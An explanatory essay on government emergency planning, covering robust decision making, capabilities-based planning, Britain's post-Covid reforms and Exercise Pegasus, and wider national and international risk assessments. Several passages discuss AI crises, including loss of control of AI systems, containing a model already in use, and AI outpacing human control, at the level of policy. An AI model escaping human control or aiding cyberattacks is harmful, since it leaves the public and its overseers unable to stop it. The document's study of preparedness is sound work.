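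Robust plans are often adaptive, meaning that planners decide beforehand how they will change course as evidence comes in. Suppose the health department signs contracts with private laboratories and keeps a list of people who could trace contacts, but expands the system only when a dangerous new virus appears. The system would start later than a permanent service, so say this plan loses 63 in an influenza pandemic, 55 in a coronavirus pandemic and 1 if neither comes. Its expected loss is 8.82 at the first group's odds, barely more than for antivirals, and 10.44 at the second group's, the lowest of the four plans. Its largest regret is 23. The department would have little reason to regret the adaptive plan whichever experts were right, although it isn't the best by every measure. These figures depend on how fast the department could expand the system, which it would have to test.

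Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that officials can use adaptivity as an excuse to put off hard choices. Waiting for more evidence, as American officials could have done before vaccinating people in 1976, is an adaptive plan only if officials also decide what evidence would make them act.

The researchers demonstrated their method on the problem of combining economic growth with a healthy environment over the twenty-first century. They rejected several plans before finding one that did well by four measures of success in a wide range of futures. Under this plan, governments would set ten-year environmental targets and adjust their policies every year to meet them, unless the cost became too high. RAND colleagues stood in for the public and invented surprises to test the plan. The researchers made no policy recommendations, because a real decision would have needed more detail and real participants.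 Their demonstration is evidence that analysts can apply the method to a difficult subject, but it can't show whether governments that use it make better decisions.

### Starting from what responders must be able to do

Robust decision making needs a set of plans to compare, and capabilities-based planning is a way to draw them up. American defence officials adopted it around 2001 to replace the method they had used since the 1960s, which was to size the armed forces using one or two detailed scenarios. Each scenario specified the enemy, the warning time and the dates on which troops would move. Davis, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, calls the older method a trick that worked reasonably well during the Cold War. The Soviet Union threatened the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so forces built to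 fight it could do many other things. The method stopped working when planners replaced the Soviet scenario with simultaneous wars against Iraq and North Korea.

A single scenario can therefore lead to broad preparations if it requires many different kinds of response. Britain's influenza scenario was enormous, but it mostly required more of one kind, looking after the sick and the dead.

Davis argues that capabilities-based planning still considers threats, although critics sometimes describe it as planning without them. He reasons that no country would spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on insurance without particular threats in mind. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) supports him, attributing the faults of earlier planning more to reliance on single scenarios than to the use of threats.

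Davis's method begins with a long list of possible events. His example has 15 entries, from a North Korean invasion of South Korea to an attack on drug lords. Planners use the list to broaden their thinking, then pick out a small number of difficult tasks that recur. He suggests seven, arguing that the armed forces will acquire most ordinary capabilities without being told to.

Next, planners break each task into parts. To stop an invading army quickly, a force must reach the area, set up its command and communications, get past the enemy's air defences and attack the advancing vehicles. Davis suggests stopping the invaders within 100 kilometres. An army that meets little resistance can cover 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so all four parts have to be ready almost immediately.

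Analysts then test different mixes of equipment, training and tactics under many conditions. In one such study, the defenders met the 100-kilometre goal only in favourable combinations, such as when the enemy moved slowly, its air defences failed within a day and enough aircraft were already nearby. Such tests show which part is holding back the rest. In a pandemic, test kits are similarly of little use if the laboratories are full or nobody phones the people who test positive.

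Finally, planners have to choose within a budget. In an imaginary table, Davis ranks a $50 million package of small bombs first for value and a $2 billion package of communications and intelligence equipment last, even though the more expensive package scores higher for effectiveness. He admits that there is no rigorous way to trade one task against another, so political leaders still have to decide which tasks matter most.

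### A trial with AI emergencies

In a pilot study in the summer of 2026, Mengesha and colleagues combined the two methods to find out which capabilities a government would need in four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks.

They tried to avoid the bias of the American planning scenarios, which mostly concerned terrorism, by choosing three yes-or-no features for each kind of crisis and looking for a scenario to match every combination. For loss of control, these were whether the AI was in a few hands or many, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. Three features with two values each give:

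2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios

The four kinds of crisis should therefore have produced 32 scenarios, but the researchers count 28 in one place and 29 in another. When several scenarios fitted a combination, they generally chose the most severe one.

They defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as cutting off an AI model that customers are already using. For each capability in each scenario, they first judged whether it was relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it because nothing else could take its place. They then rated its effectiveness and its harmful side effects on three-point scales.

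Keeping these ratings separate let them apply several decision rules to the same data. For each rule, they calculated the share of scenarios in which a capability qualified.

| Rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly, and its side effects are not severe |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, and its side effects are not severe |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly, and costs only money and effort |
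| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly, and has no substitute |
| Worst case | It helps at least partly and has no substitute in a scenario that threatens human existence |

"No-regret" here is an everyday term and doesn't refer to Savage's calculation.

Getting government bodies to act together and working with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. If that held up in a larger study, a government could start on both before deciding how cautious to be. But the ranking changed when the researchers counted only decisive capabilities. Getting government bodies to act together then qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use qualified in 32%, more than any other capability. A government that relied on the no-regret ranking alone might coordinate well but be unable to contain a model already in use.

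The researchers rated 13 capabilities and judged that a government usually could not improvise 12 of them. In the most demanding loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 were also indispensable. They conclude that a government with only some of these capabilities may in effect have nothing. Biological and cyber emergencies looked easier because existing institutions could handle more of the response.

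These results are very preliminary, as the researchers say repeatedly. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice. They made the ratings themselves, and many of the actions have never been carried out by any government, so "indispensable" is an informed guess. Their preference for severe scenarios probably made more capabilities look indispensable.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge other limits that would remain even in a complete study. A different team would choose different features and so find different scenarios. The choice to weight every scenario equally gives more influence to kinds of crisis with more entries. The ratings can rank capabilities, but they are too coarse to show how much a government should spend on each. The method also doesn't cover which capabilities a particular country already has or when it should start investing.

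### Putting a price on disasters that haven't happened

Choosing combinations of features spreads scenarios more evenly but doesn't ensure that anyone will think of the right features. Insurers sometimes deal with this by writing a detailed story and estimating what the events would cost. In a 2024 exercise for the American government's terrorism insurance programme, they had to imagine that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta at 11am on a Tuesday. The instructions gave the street corner, the wind direction and the neighbourhoods affected. Insurers then estimated their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and employees' medical care.

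*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this regularly for AI. A public or private agency would write a detailed account of a catastrophe and send it to underwriters, the specialists who decide what risks an insurer will accept and at what price. The underwriters would estimate the event's probability and cost, and update their figures as real accidents occurred. The agency would then combine the estimates into a new assessment of that type of risk, publish it with the story, and repeat the process with another story.

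The researchers sort disasters into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of. Each story is meant to move one disaster out of the last group. They want to avoid what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

In the simplest insurance model that Carpenter and colleagues discuss, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event. An underwriter who relied only on past events would enter zero for a disaster that had never happened. An invented scenario with a 1 in 500 chance of occurring each year and a cost of £20 billion would instead give an expected loss of £40 million a year. That figure may be badly wrong, but people can dispute it, which they can't do if the ​disaster is left out.

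The proposal also adds a check on alarming stories. In a detailed narrative, underwriters can examine each step from cause to harm. If the story has five steps after the first event, and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five happen is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = about 3%

Vivid details can make a story feel more likely even though they make it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues therefore have good reason to keep the people who write the stories separate from those who estimate the odds. They also want the stories to include points at which someone could have prevented the disaster, which would help planners decide what to prepare as well as how much to worry.

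The idea has a serious weakness for the hardest AI risks. Underwriters price fires and car accidents well because they have long records of both, but they have no such record for loss of control of AI. Asking them for a probability would make preparations depend on a number no one can estimate reliably, which robust decision making was meant to avoid. Their estimates of damage may be more useful than their probabilities, since an insurer can often estimate what a week without electricity would cost without knowing what might cause it.

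Carpenter and colleagues argue partly from a mathematical model, in which they assume that nobody forgets an imagined disaster and that someone records it in enough detail to value it. The British health department's neglect of the lessons from Exercise Alice suggests otherwise.

### Can governments afford to plan this way?

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended using a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst-case scenarios. It also wanted assessors to consider how to prevent emergencies, how one risk might worsen another, and what the country could do. But Katharine Hammond had told the inquiry that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat lacked the capacity for several pandemic scenarios.

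Her objection is reasonable if every scenario needs its own plan, with its own stocks, training and exercises, because a team of the same size would do each one badly. Considering several scenarios while choosing one set of preparations takes far fewer resources. The health department in the example compared three scenarios but bought only one system. Britain needed to consider only one more scenario to expose its lack of testing.

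The analysis has a cost too. A complete version of the AI study, with 65 capabilities, 28 scenarios and five ratings for each pairing, could require up to:

65 × 28 × 5 = 9,100 judgements

Each additional expert who rated the full set would add the same number again. The five researchers ran out of time after a fifth of the list. They tried using AI models for some of the rating, but say someone would first have to check the models' answers against experts'. A small emergency-planning office would do better to start with the few preparations it is about to pay for and look for plausible scenarios in which they would be useless. This would miss some good alternatives, but staff could probably do it in weeks.

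A broad plan can also be too vague to follow. South Korea's general disaster plan did not stop MERS from spreading through the country's hospitals. A laboratory manager can't act on an aim such as "be able to test the population" without knowing how many tests are needed, how soon, and where the samples will come from. Davis agrees that planners need concrete, specific scenarios, and that people think harder about a danger that seems real. Planners can choose capabilities that suit many scenarios, then practise them in one detailed scenario at a time, changing the scenario each year. Staff who have rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak one year and a contaminated water supply the next will still have precise instructions, but are less likely to assume that every emergency will look the same.

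A harder objection to answer is that choosing the scenarios is itself a way of framing the risk. Suppose someone adds a fourth scenario to the pandemic example, an influenza that spreads too fast for tracers to keep up. Antivirals lose 50, doing nothing loses 110, and testing loses 113 because it adds cost and achieves nothing. Testing now has a regret of 63 in that scenario, which is higher than antivirals' largest regret of 50. Under minimax regret, the department would switch to antivirals even if the new scenario were extremely unlikely, so whoever chooses the scenarios can control the decision.

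Lempert and colleagues think it is safer to include too many futures than too few, because people can later remove an implausible one but can't examine one that nobody generated. That is good advice for finding weaknesses, but it becomes dangerous if planners then apply minimax regret to the whole list without checking it, since one absurd scenario could determine the result. Planners should publish which scenario determined the result and how the result would change without it. They can also ask people who favour different remedies to write their own lists. These steps make the framing easier to challenge, though they don't remove it.

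### When a narrow plan is better

Even if analyzing many scenarios took no effort, preparing for them would have a drawback, because equipment that does several jobs often does each less well. A narrow plan is better when planners understand the threat well, the remedy is specific to it, and substitutes would do little good.

A hospital in an area with one common venomous snake should stock the antivenom, because it knows roughly how many patients to expect and which antivenom they need. Better ambulances and more nurses would help with many emergencies, but they can't neutralise the venom. A workshop on all the other animals that might bite people would add little.

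In the pandemic example, testing had the smallest maximum regret partly because it still helped against influenza, reducing the loss from 100 to 60. If it had reduced the loss only to 95, its maximum regret would have been 55, and antivirals, at 50, would have been the better choice even under a rule that ignores the odds. With the original figures, a department that trusted its odds and put the chance of a coronavirus pandemic well below 5.7% could choose antivirals because their expected loss would be lower.

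Smallpox vaccine meets the conditions fairly well. Doctors understand the disease, and no general improvement in hospitals would protect people the way the vaccine does. But the chance of an attack is very uncertain, which is a reason to store the vaccine instead of giving it in advance.

Britain's influenza planning met only some of the conditions. Influenza was well understood and had its own drugs and vaccines, but the testing and isolation that officials neglected would have helped against other diseases too. Britain could have kept its influenza stockpile and still paid for a survey of its laboratories.

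## Have governments broadened their risk assessments since Covid-19?

Since 2022 the British government has changed how it assesses risks, replaced its pandemic strategy and run the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. The WHO and the United States have also widened the range of dangers they consider. Governments can make changes like these and still only get better at handling the emergency they already expect. Preparing for a threat outside the main scenario, such as a deadly mosquito-borne virus or two emergencies at once, is a harder test of the reforms.

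### One scenario for each risk

The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed Britain's national risk assessment for the Cabinet Office and recommended that officials describe a range of scenarios for each risk and give less weight to likelihood when deciding what to prepare for. This is sensible because estimates of likelihood can be uncertain. The Covid inquiry later also called for a range of scenarios in its first report, published in July 2024.

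Officials have adopted part of this advice. According to the Cabinet Office's progress report *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (July 2026), they now assess risks two to five years ahead, compared with one or two in 2019, and update entries on a rolling basis. Panels of outside experts review the entries. Officials also have a tool that estimates how many people a given emergency would hit especially hard, which starts to address the inquiry's complaint that planners neglected vulnerable people.

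But the same report still describes one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. The Cabinet Office is reviewing its method, partly so that it can consider several scenarios, and plans to make changes from 2027, at least two and a half years after the inquiry's recommendation.

In an update on the inquiry's recommendations, the UK government (2025) reported that it had begun work on a more ambitious change with the Royal Academy of Engineering. The new assessment would consider what the country is able to do across a broader range of scenarios, alongside the damage each would cause. In July 2025 the government was still setting up the expert group that would advise on the method.

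Officials rate 23 response capabilities in an internal review called the National Capabilities Assessment. In 2026 a red team, a group whose job is to look for weaknesses, challenged this review for the first time. The review helps to connect risk assessment to practical preparation, a link the inquiry also found to be weak. An honest review in 2019 would probably have exposed the unusable masks and the shortage of social care.

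It would probably have missed mass testing, though, because officials rate capabilities against the reasonable worst-case scenarios, and the 2019 scenarios didn't require mass testing. A red team might have noticed the gap if its members had been free to question the scenarios as well as the ratings. Outsiders can't check how free the 2026 team was, because the review is internal.

In July 2025, the UK government also released its first public analysis of slow-moving risks, the Chronic Risks Analysis. It lists 26 risks under seven themes, including security, technology, the environment and the economy. Planners can use it to see how a gradual change might make a sudden emergency worse, but they still have to write such combinations into their plans.

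### Planning for five routes of transmission

In March 2026 the UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* replaced the 2011 influenza strategy. The new strategy starts from how a disease spreads rather than from a particular virus. The five main routes are through the air, by touch, in food or water, through blood or sex, and by insects or other carriers.

Grouping diseases by how they spread is useful because the route of transmission largely determines the remedies. Masks and ventilation help against an airborne disease, while a mosquito-borne one calls for insect control and a waterborne one for clean water. Officials can prepare these measures before anyone has identified the virus. A plan of this kind for severe respiratory diseases would have covered Covid-19.

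The UK government (2026) sets out how it will carry out the strategy in England by 2030. It wants testing that can expand to the whole population if necessary, contact tracing that can grow with an outbreak, and stronger arrangements for border health measures. It also promises to gather evidence on measures such as social restrictions. Education officials are working on remote teaching and on ways to keep as many children as possible in school. Departments will work out the cost of their plans in advance. Ministers had to improvise most of these things in 2020.

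However, the strategy is explicitly not a plan for responding to a pandemic. When the government published it, Britain officially aimed to be ready for a mosquito-borne pandemic but had no finished plan for one. Officials had tested only a draft plan for respiratory diseases, which the health department was to begin adapting to the other four routes later in 2026.

Starting with respiratory diseases is reasonable, since they can spread quickly in any climate and are hard to avoid. But the 2011 strategy was also supposed to be adaptable to other diseases, and nobody adapted it. The new strategy will be broader in practice only if officials finish the other four plans.

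Five plans could also be narrow if they differ only in the route of transmission. Influenza and Covid-19 both spread through the air, but they give contact tracers different amounts of time. HIV spread for years before doctors recognised AIDS, so a plan for blood-borne diseases that assumed a sudden outbreak would have been little use against it. Some diseases spread by several routes at once. Officials will therefore need to vary the speed and severity of the disease within each plan, as well as the route.

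The government has funded the strategy with about £1 billion for health protection in the current spending period, roughly a tenth of what the previous government wasted on protective equipment during Covid-19. Later funding depends on future spending reviews, so it could shrink as memories of the pandemic fade.

It is also spending £250 million over this Parliament on a new biosecurity centre in Harlow, Essex, but doesn't expect the whole site to be working until 2038. If influenza pandemics have a 3% chance of starting in any year, as officials told Matt Hancock in 2018, the chance of at least one in the 12 years from 2026 is:

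1 − 0.97¹² = about 31%

Existing laboratories will have to do the work in the meantime. They and other public services have recently had some practice with unusual outbreaks, including one of hantavirus on the ship MV Hondius in May 2026, after which the government helped bring home more than 20 British nationals. But Britain could already manage small, imported outbreaks before Covid-19, and only a large outbreak or a demanding exercise can show whether it could now manage thousands of cases.

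### Exercise Pegasus

The government tried to provide such an exercise in autumn 2025 with Exercise Pegasus. It involved every government department, the devolved governments and local resilience forums, and thousands of people took part (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The health department led the exercise and delivered it with the UK Health Security Agency.

The organisers invented a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden weakness in the limbs. Participants responded over three days, one for each phase of the pandemic.

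| Date | Phase |
|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | Emergence of the disease |
| 9 October 2025 | Containment |
| 30 October 2025 | Mitigation |

This was a clear improvement on Exercise Cygnus, which had skipped the first two phases. The organisers also avoided both influenza and a repeat of Covid-19, so participants who had memorised the response to either disease would have had to reconsider at least the symptoms and the patients most at risk.

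Pegasus covered less than the inquiry had asked for. The inquiry recommended testing every stage of a pandemic, from the first outbreak to several waves over a number of years (reproduced in Scottish Government, 2026). Pegasus spent three days on the early phases, so it couldn't show whether hospitals would have enough staff in a third winter, or whether people would still be following the rules by then.

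The organisers left recovery for a fourth phase, which a minister told the Lords was planned for summer 2026, according to Westminster Brief. The choice of virus makes that phase more important, since people left paralysed could need months of rehabilitation after infections had fallen.

The government argues that lessons from one disease will apply to others. That is probably true of lessons about who takes decisions and how departments share information, but it is less true of the measures used to control each disease. Officials used Pegasus to test their draft plan for respiratory diseases, so they learned little about killing mosquitoes or protecting a water supply.

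The UK government reports that early findings from Exercise Pegasus point to a need for clearer decision-making roles and guidance, particularly for local bodies. Some local bodies had raised similar problems before the exercise began. *Pandemic pandemonium*, in the local-government magazine The MJ, describes feedback from 17 local resilience forums that took part in Exercise Solaris, a discussion held to prepare for Pegasus. The forums cited inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources.

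The full report on the Pegasus exercise is due in winter 2026 and doesn't appear to have come out by the end of November. The government had said reports on its largest exercises might take up to 12 months, and more than a year has passed since the third exercise day. Waiting for the recovery phase may explain the delay. Officials have at least used the interim findings in the new strategy.

### Who checks the plans?

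The inquiry also wanted an independent body, established by law, to examine the country's preparedness for emergencies that affect everyone. The government agreed that outside scrutiny would reduce the risk of groupthink but didn't think it needed a new statutory body. It chose expert panels instead. The UK Resilience Academy, which trains people for emergencies, will convene them on the Cabinet Office's instructions. Each panel, chaired by someone from outside government, will read the plans for one risk and interview the officials responsible. The government has promised to publish the panels' conclusions and its own response, except where security prevents it.

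Panels have some advantages over a permanent body, because their members can be specialists in the risk they are examining and the government can set them up without waiting for legislation. But they will examine the most serious risks in the national assessment one at a time, so no panel will have the job of finding a danger that officials have left off that list. For example, a panel on influenza in 2018 could have criticised the stockpile of masks without asking about coronaviruses, unless its chair interpreted its remit broadly.

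A statutory body could choose its own subjects and follow up on a recommendation for years. It might also come to focus on the official list of risks as narrowly as everyone else, so the law would have to leave it free to examine other risks. The idea still has supporters in Parliament. Westminster Brief reports that one peer called for a body like the Climate Change Committee, which advises the government on climate policy and monitors its progress, to mark the government's "homework" on preparedness.

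Ministers also rejected a single UK-wide emergency strategy, which they thought would be unwieldy and would not suit the division of powers with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They declined to drop the system of lead departments, but the Cabinet Office now shares leadership on risks that affect the whole country and has written internal plans for when it would take over. This partly addresses the complaint that the health department had to plan for measures it couldn't order.

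Several of the changes that ministers did accept have taken longer than they expected.

| Commitment | Timetable given in July 2025 | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic strategy | Autumn 2025 | Published in March 2026 |
| Response plan for respiratory diseases | Summer 2025 | Tested in draft in autumn 2025, with lessons from Pegasus still to be added in March 2026 |
| Guidance on what lead departments must do | End of 2025 | Still to be published in March 2026 |
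| Independent expert panels | At work from April 2026 | A pilot in December 2025, with the full programme yet to begin in July 2026 |

The government had good reason to wait for the first results of Pegasus, because getting a plan right is worth a delay of a few months. Officials were far slower to act on the lessons of Exercise Cygnus. The government now publishes a dashboard of its progress on the inquiry's recommendations, so outsiders can see when it falls behind on a commitment. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to the dashboard.

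The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (16 November 2026) concludes that the government "appears complacent" and that the UK is underprepared. The committee thinks most plans are out of date because they deal with a single emergency, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, rather than several that happen together or trigger one another.

Someone who plans separately for a pandemic and a trade disruption might rate both as manageable but miss the danger of their happening together. For example, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee reports that Britain imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin-type antibiotics from China, and that Britain's last antibiotic factory closed in 2025. Bacterial pneumonia often follows influenza, so an influenza pandemic that shut Chinese factories could increase Britain's need for antibiotics while cutting off supplies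 from China.

The committee's criticism is a little too sweeping, because the 2026 risk register does contain some linked scenarios. But listing them is only a start. *Are we ready?* (Williams, 2026), a consultant's summary of the findings, says the committee wants departments to include linked scenarios in their own plans and in national exercises. That would be a better test than adding more entries to the register.

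The committee also wants a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience and a legal duty on companies and public bodies to stress-test their systems. It also wants a single national resilience strategy, according to the UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). This strategy is much like the document ministers had already refused to write. The Cabinet Office replied that it was considering the recommendations, and pointed to its spending on pandemics and a large home defence exercise planned for 2027, according to London Business News' *‘Britain is dangerously exposed’*.

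### Five futures for AI

British officials have written the range of AI scenarios that their main risk assessment lacks. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, updates the office's 2023 set. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the five new scenarios range from slowing progress, with less disruption than expected, to a rapid take-off. In one, the economy booms while people remain involved in most tasks. In another, AI advances quickly and displaces many workers, according to Financial Express' *AI and 2030*.

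Officials can use the scenarios to find assumptions that hold in only some futures. A retraining programme might work well if AI slowly changes people's jobs but achieve little if AI replaces most office work in three years. A minister could then decide in advance at what employment figures the government would switch policies. This is much closer to robust planning than preparing for a single worst case.

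However, no published emergency plan appears to be based on the scenarios, and the office describes them as "not a statement of policy". The Living Library's *AI Scenarios 2030* quotes the office as saying that departments used the earlier set widely, but a department can discuss a scenario in a workshop without changing what it buys or whom it hires. A month after the new set came out, the Cabinet Office wrote in its progress report that AI posed risks to jobs, trust and cybersecurity and that it would "continue to explore" them.

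The scenarios also describe broad conditions in 2030 rather than emergencies. They could help the Treasury prepare for falling tax revenue, but, like the AI entry in the national risk register, they include no procedure a duty officer could follow to get a runaway system shut down.

By late November, ministers were treating the subject more urgently. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems.

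Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree principles for AI when Britain hosts its summit in 2027. He also said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack that had just forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. Existing plans for cyberattacks should help with such emergencies, so loss of control of AI is a better test of whether planning has broadened. Britain has published much more about how AI might develop than about what officials would do if they had to stop it.

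### Pathogen families and an international agreement

The WHO has broadened its research priorities in a way that resembles Britain's five routes. Since 2018 its list of priority diseases had included "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown disease that could cause an epidemic, but this gave laboratories nothing in particular to study. In *Pathogens Prioritization* (2024), the WHO advised researchers to work on whole families of viruses and bacteria, after more than 200 scientists had assessed 28 families of viruses and one core group of bacteria.

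Researchers can study one virus, called a prototype pathogen, to learn how to make tests, drugs and vaccines for others in its family. Before 2020, for example, scientists working on a MERS vaccine learned how to stabilise the coronavirus spike protein, a technique later used in several Covid-19 vaccines. This approach would have served Britain better than a list of known diseases, because SARS and MERS would both have drawn planners' attention to the wider coronavirus family.

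Related pathogens can still differ in how they spread and whom they harm, so work on a prototype gives researchers a head start on a vaccine rather than a finished one. The WHO's advice also covers only research, so a country could follow it closely and still lack contact tracers or spare hospital beds.

The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's member states adopted in May 2025, covers pandemics caused by any pathogen. It commits countries to work on prevention, surveillance and fairer access to medical products. It doesn't give the WHO the power to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

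Governments left one of the hardest questions in the WHO Pandemic Agreement to an annex: how countries should share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and how much of the resulting vaccines and drugs they should receive in return. Countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and it will come into force only after 60 of them have ratified it. Until then, it is a broad, non-binding statement of intent. The United States withdrew from the negotiations in 2025 and has not committed to that statement.

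### America's catastrophic risk assessment

The United States has gone further than Britain in considering the largest disasters. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security to assess events that could seriously set back human civilisation. RAND did the assessment and published it in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It examined six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

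This range is much wider than that of the National Planning Scenarios. It could also help planners find needs that several hazards share. A large asteroid impact, a supervolcano and a nuclear war could each put enough dust or soot into the air to block sunlight and ruin harvests. A government that worked out how to feed people without a normal harvest would be better prepared for all three, even if it didn't know which was most likely.

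Congress seems to have recognised that assessing risks isn't enough to prepare for them. The act also requires the department to supplement federal emergency plans with a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe, and then to test that strategy in an exercise. These steps matter more to preparedness than the list of hazards. But if the exercise covered only a pandemic, officials could satisfy much of the law without learning whether they could feed the country after a failed harvest.
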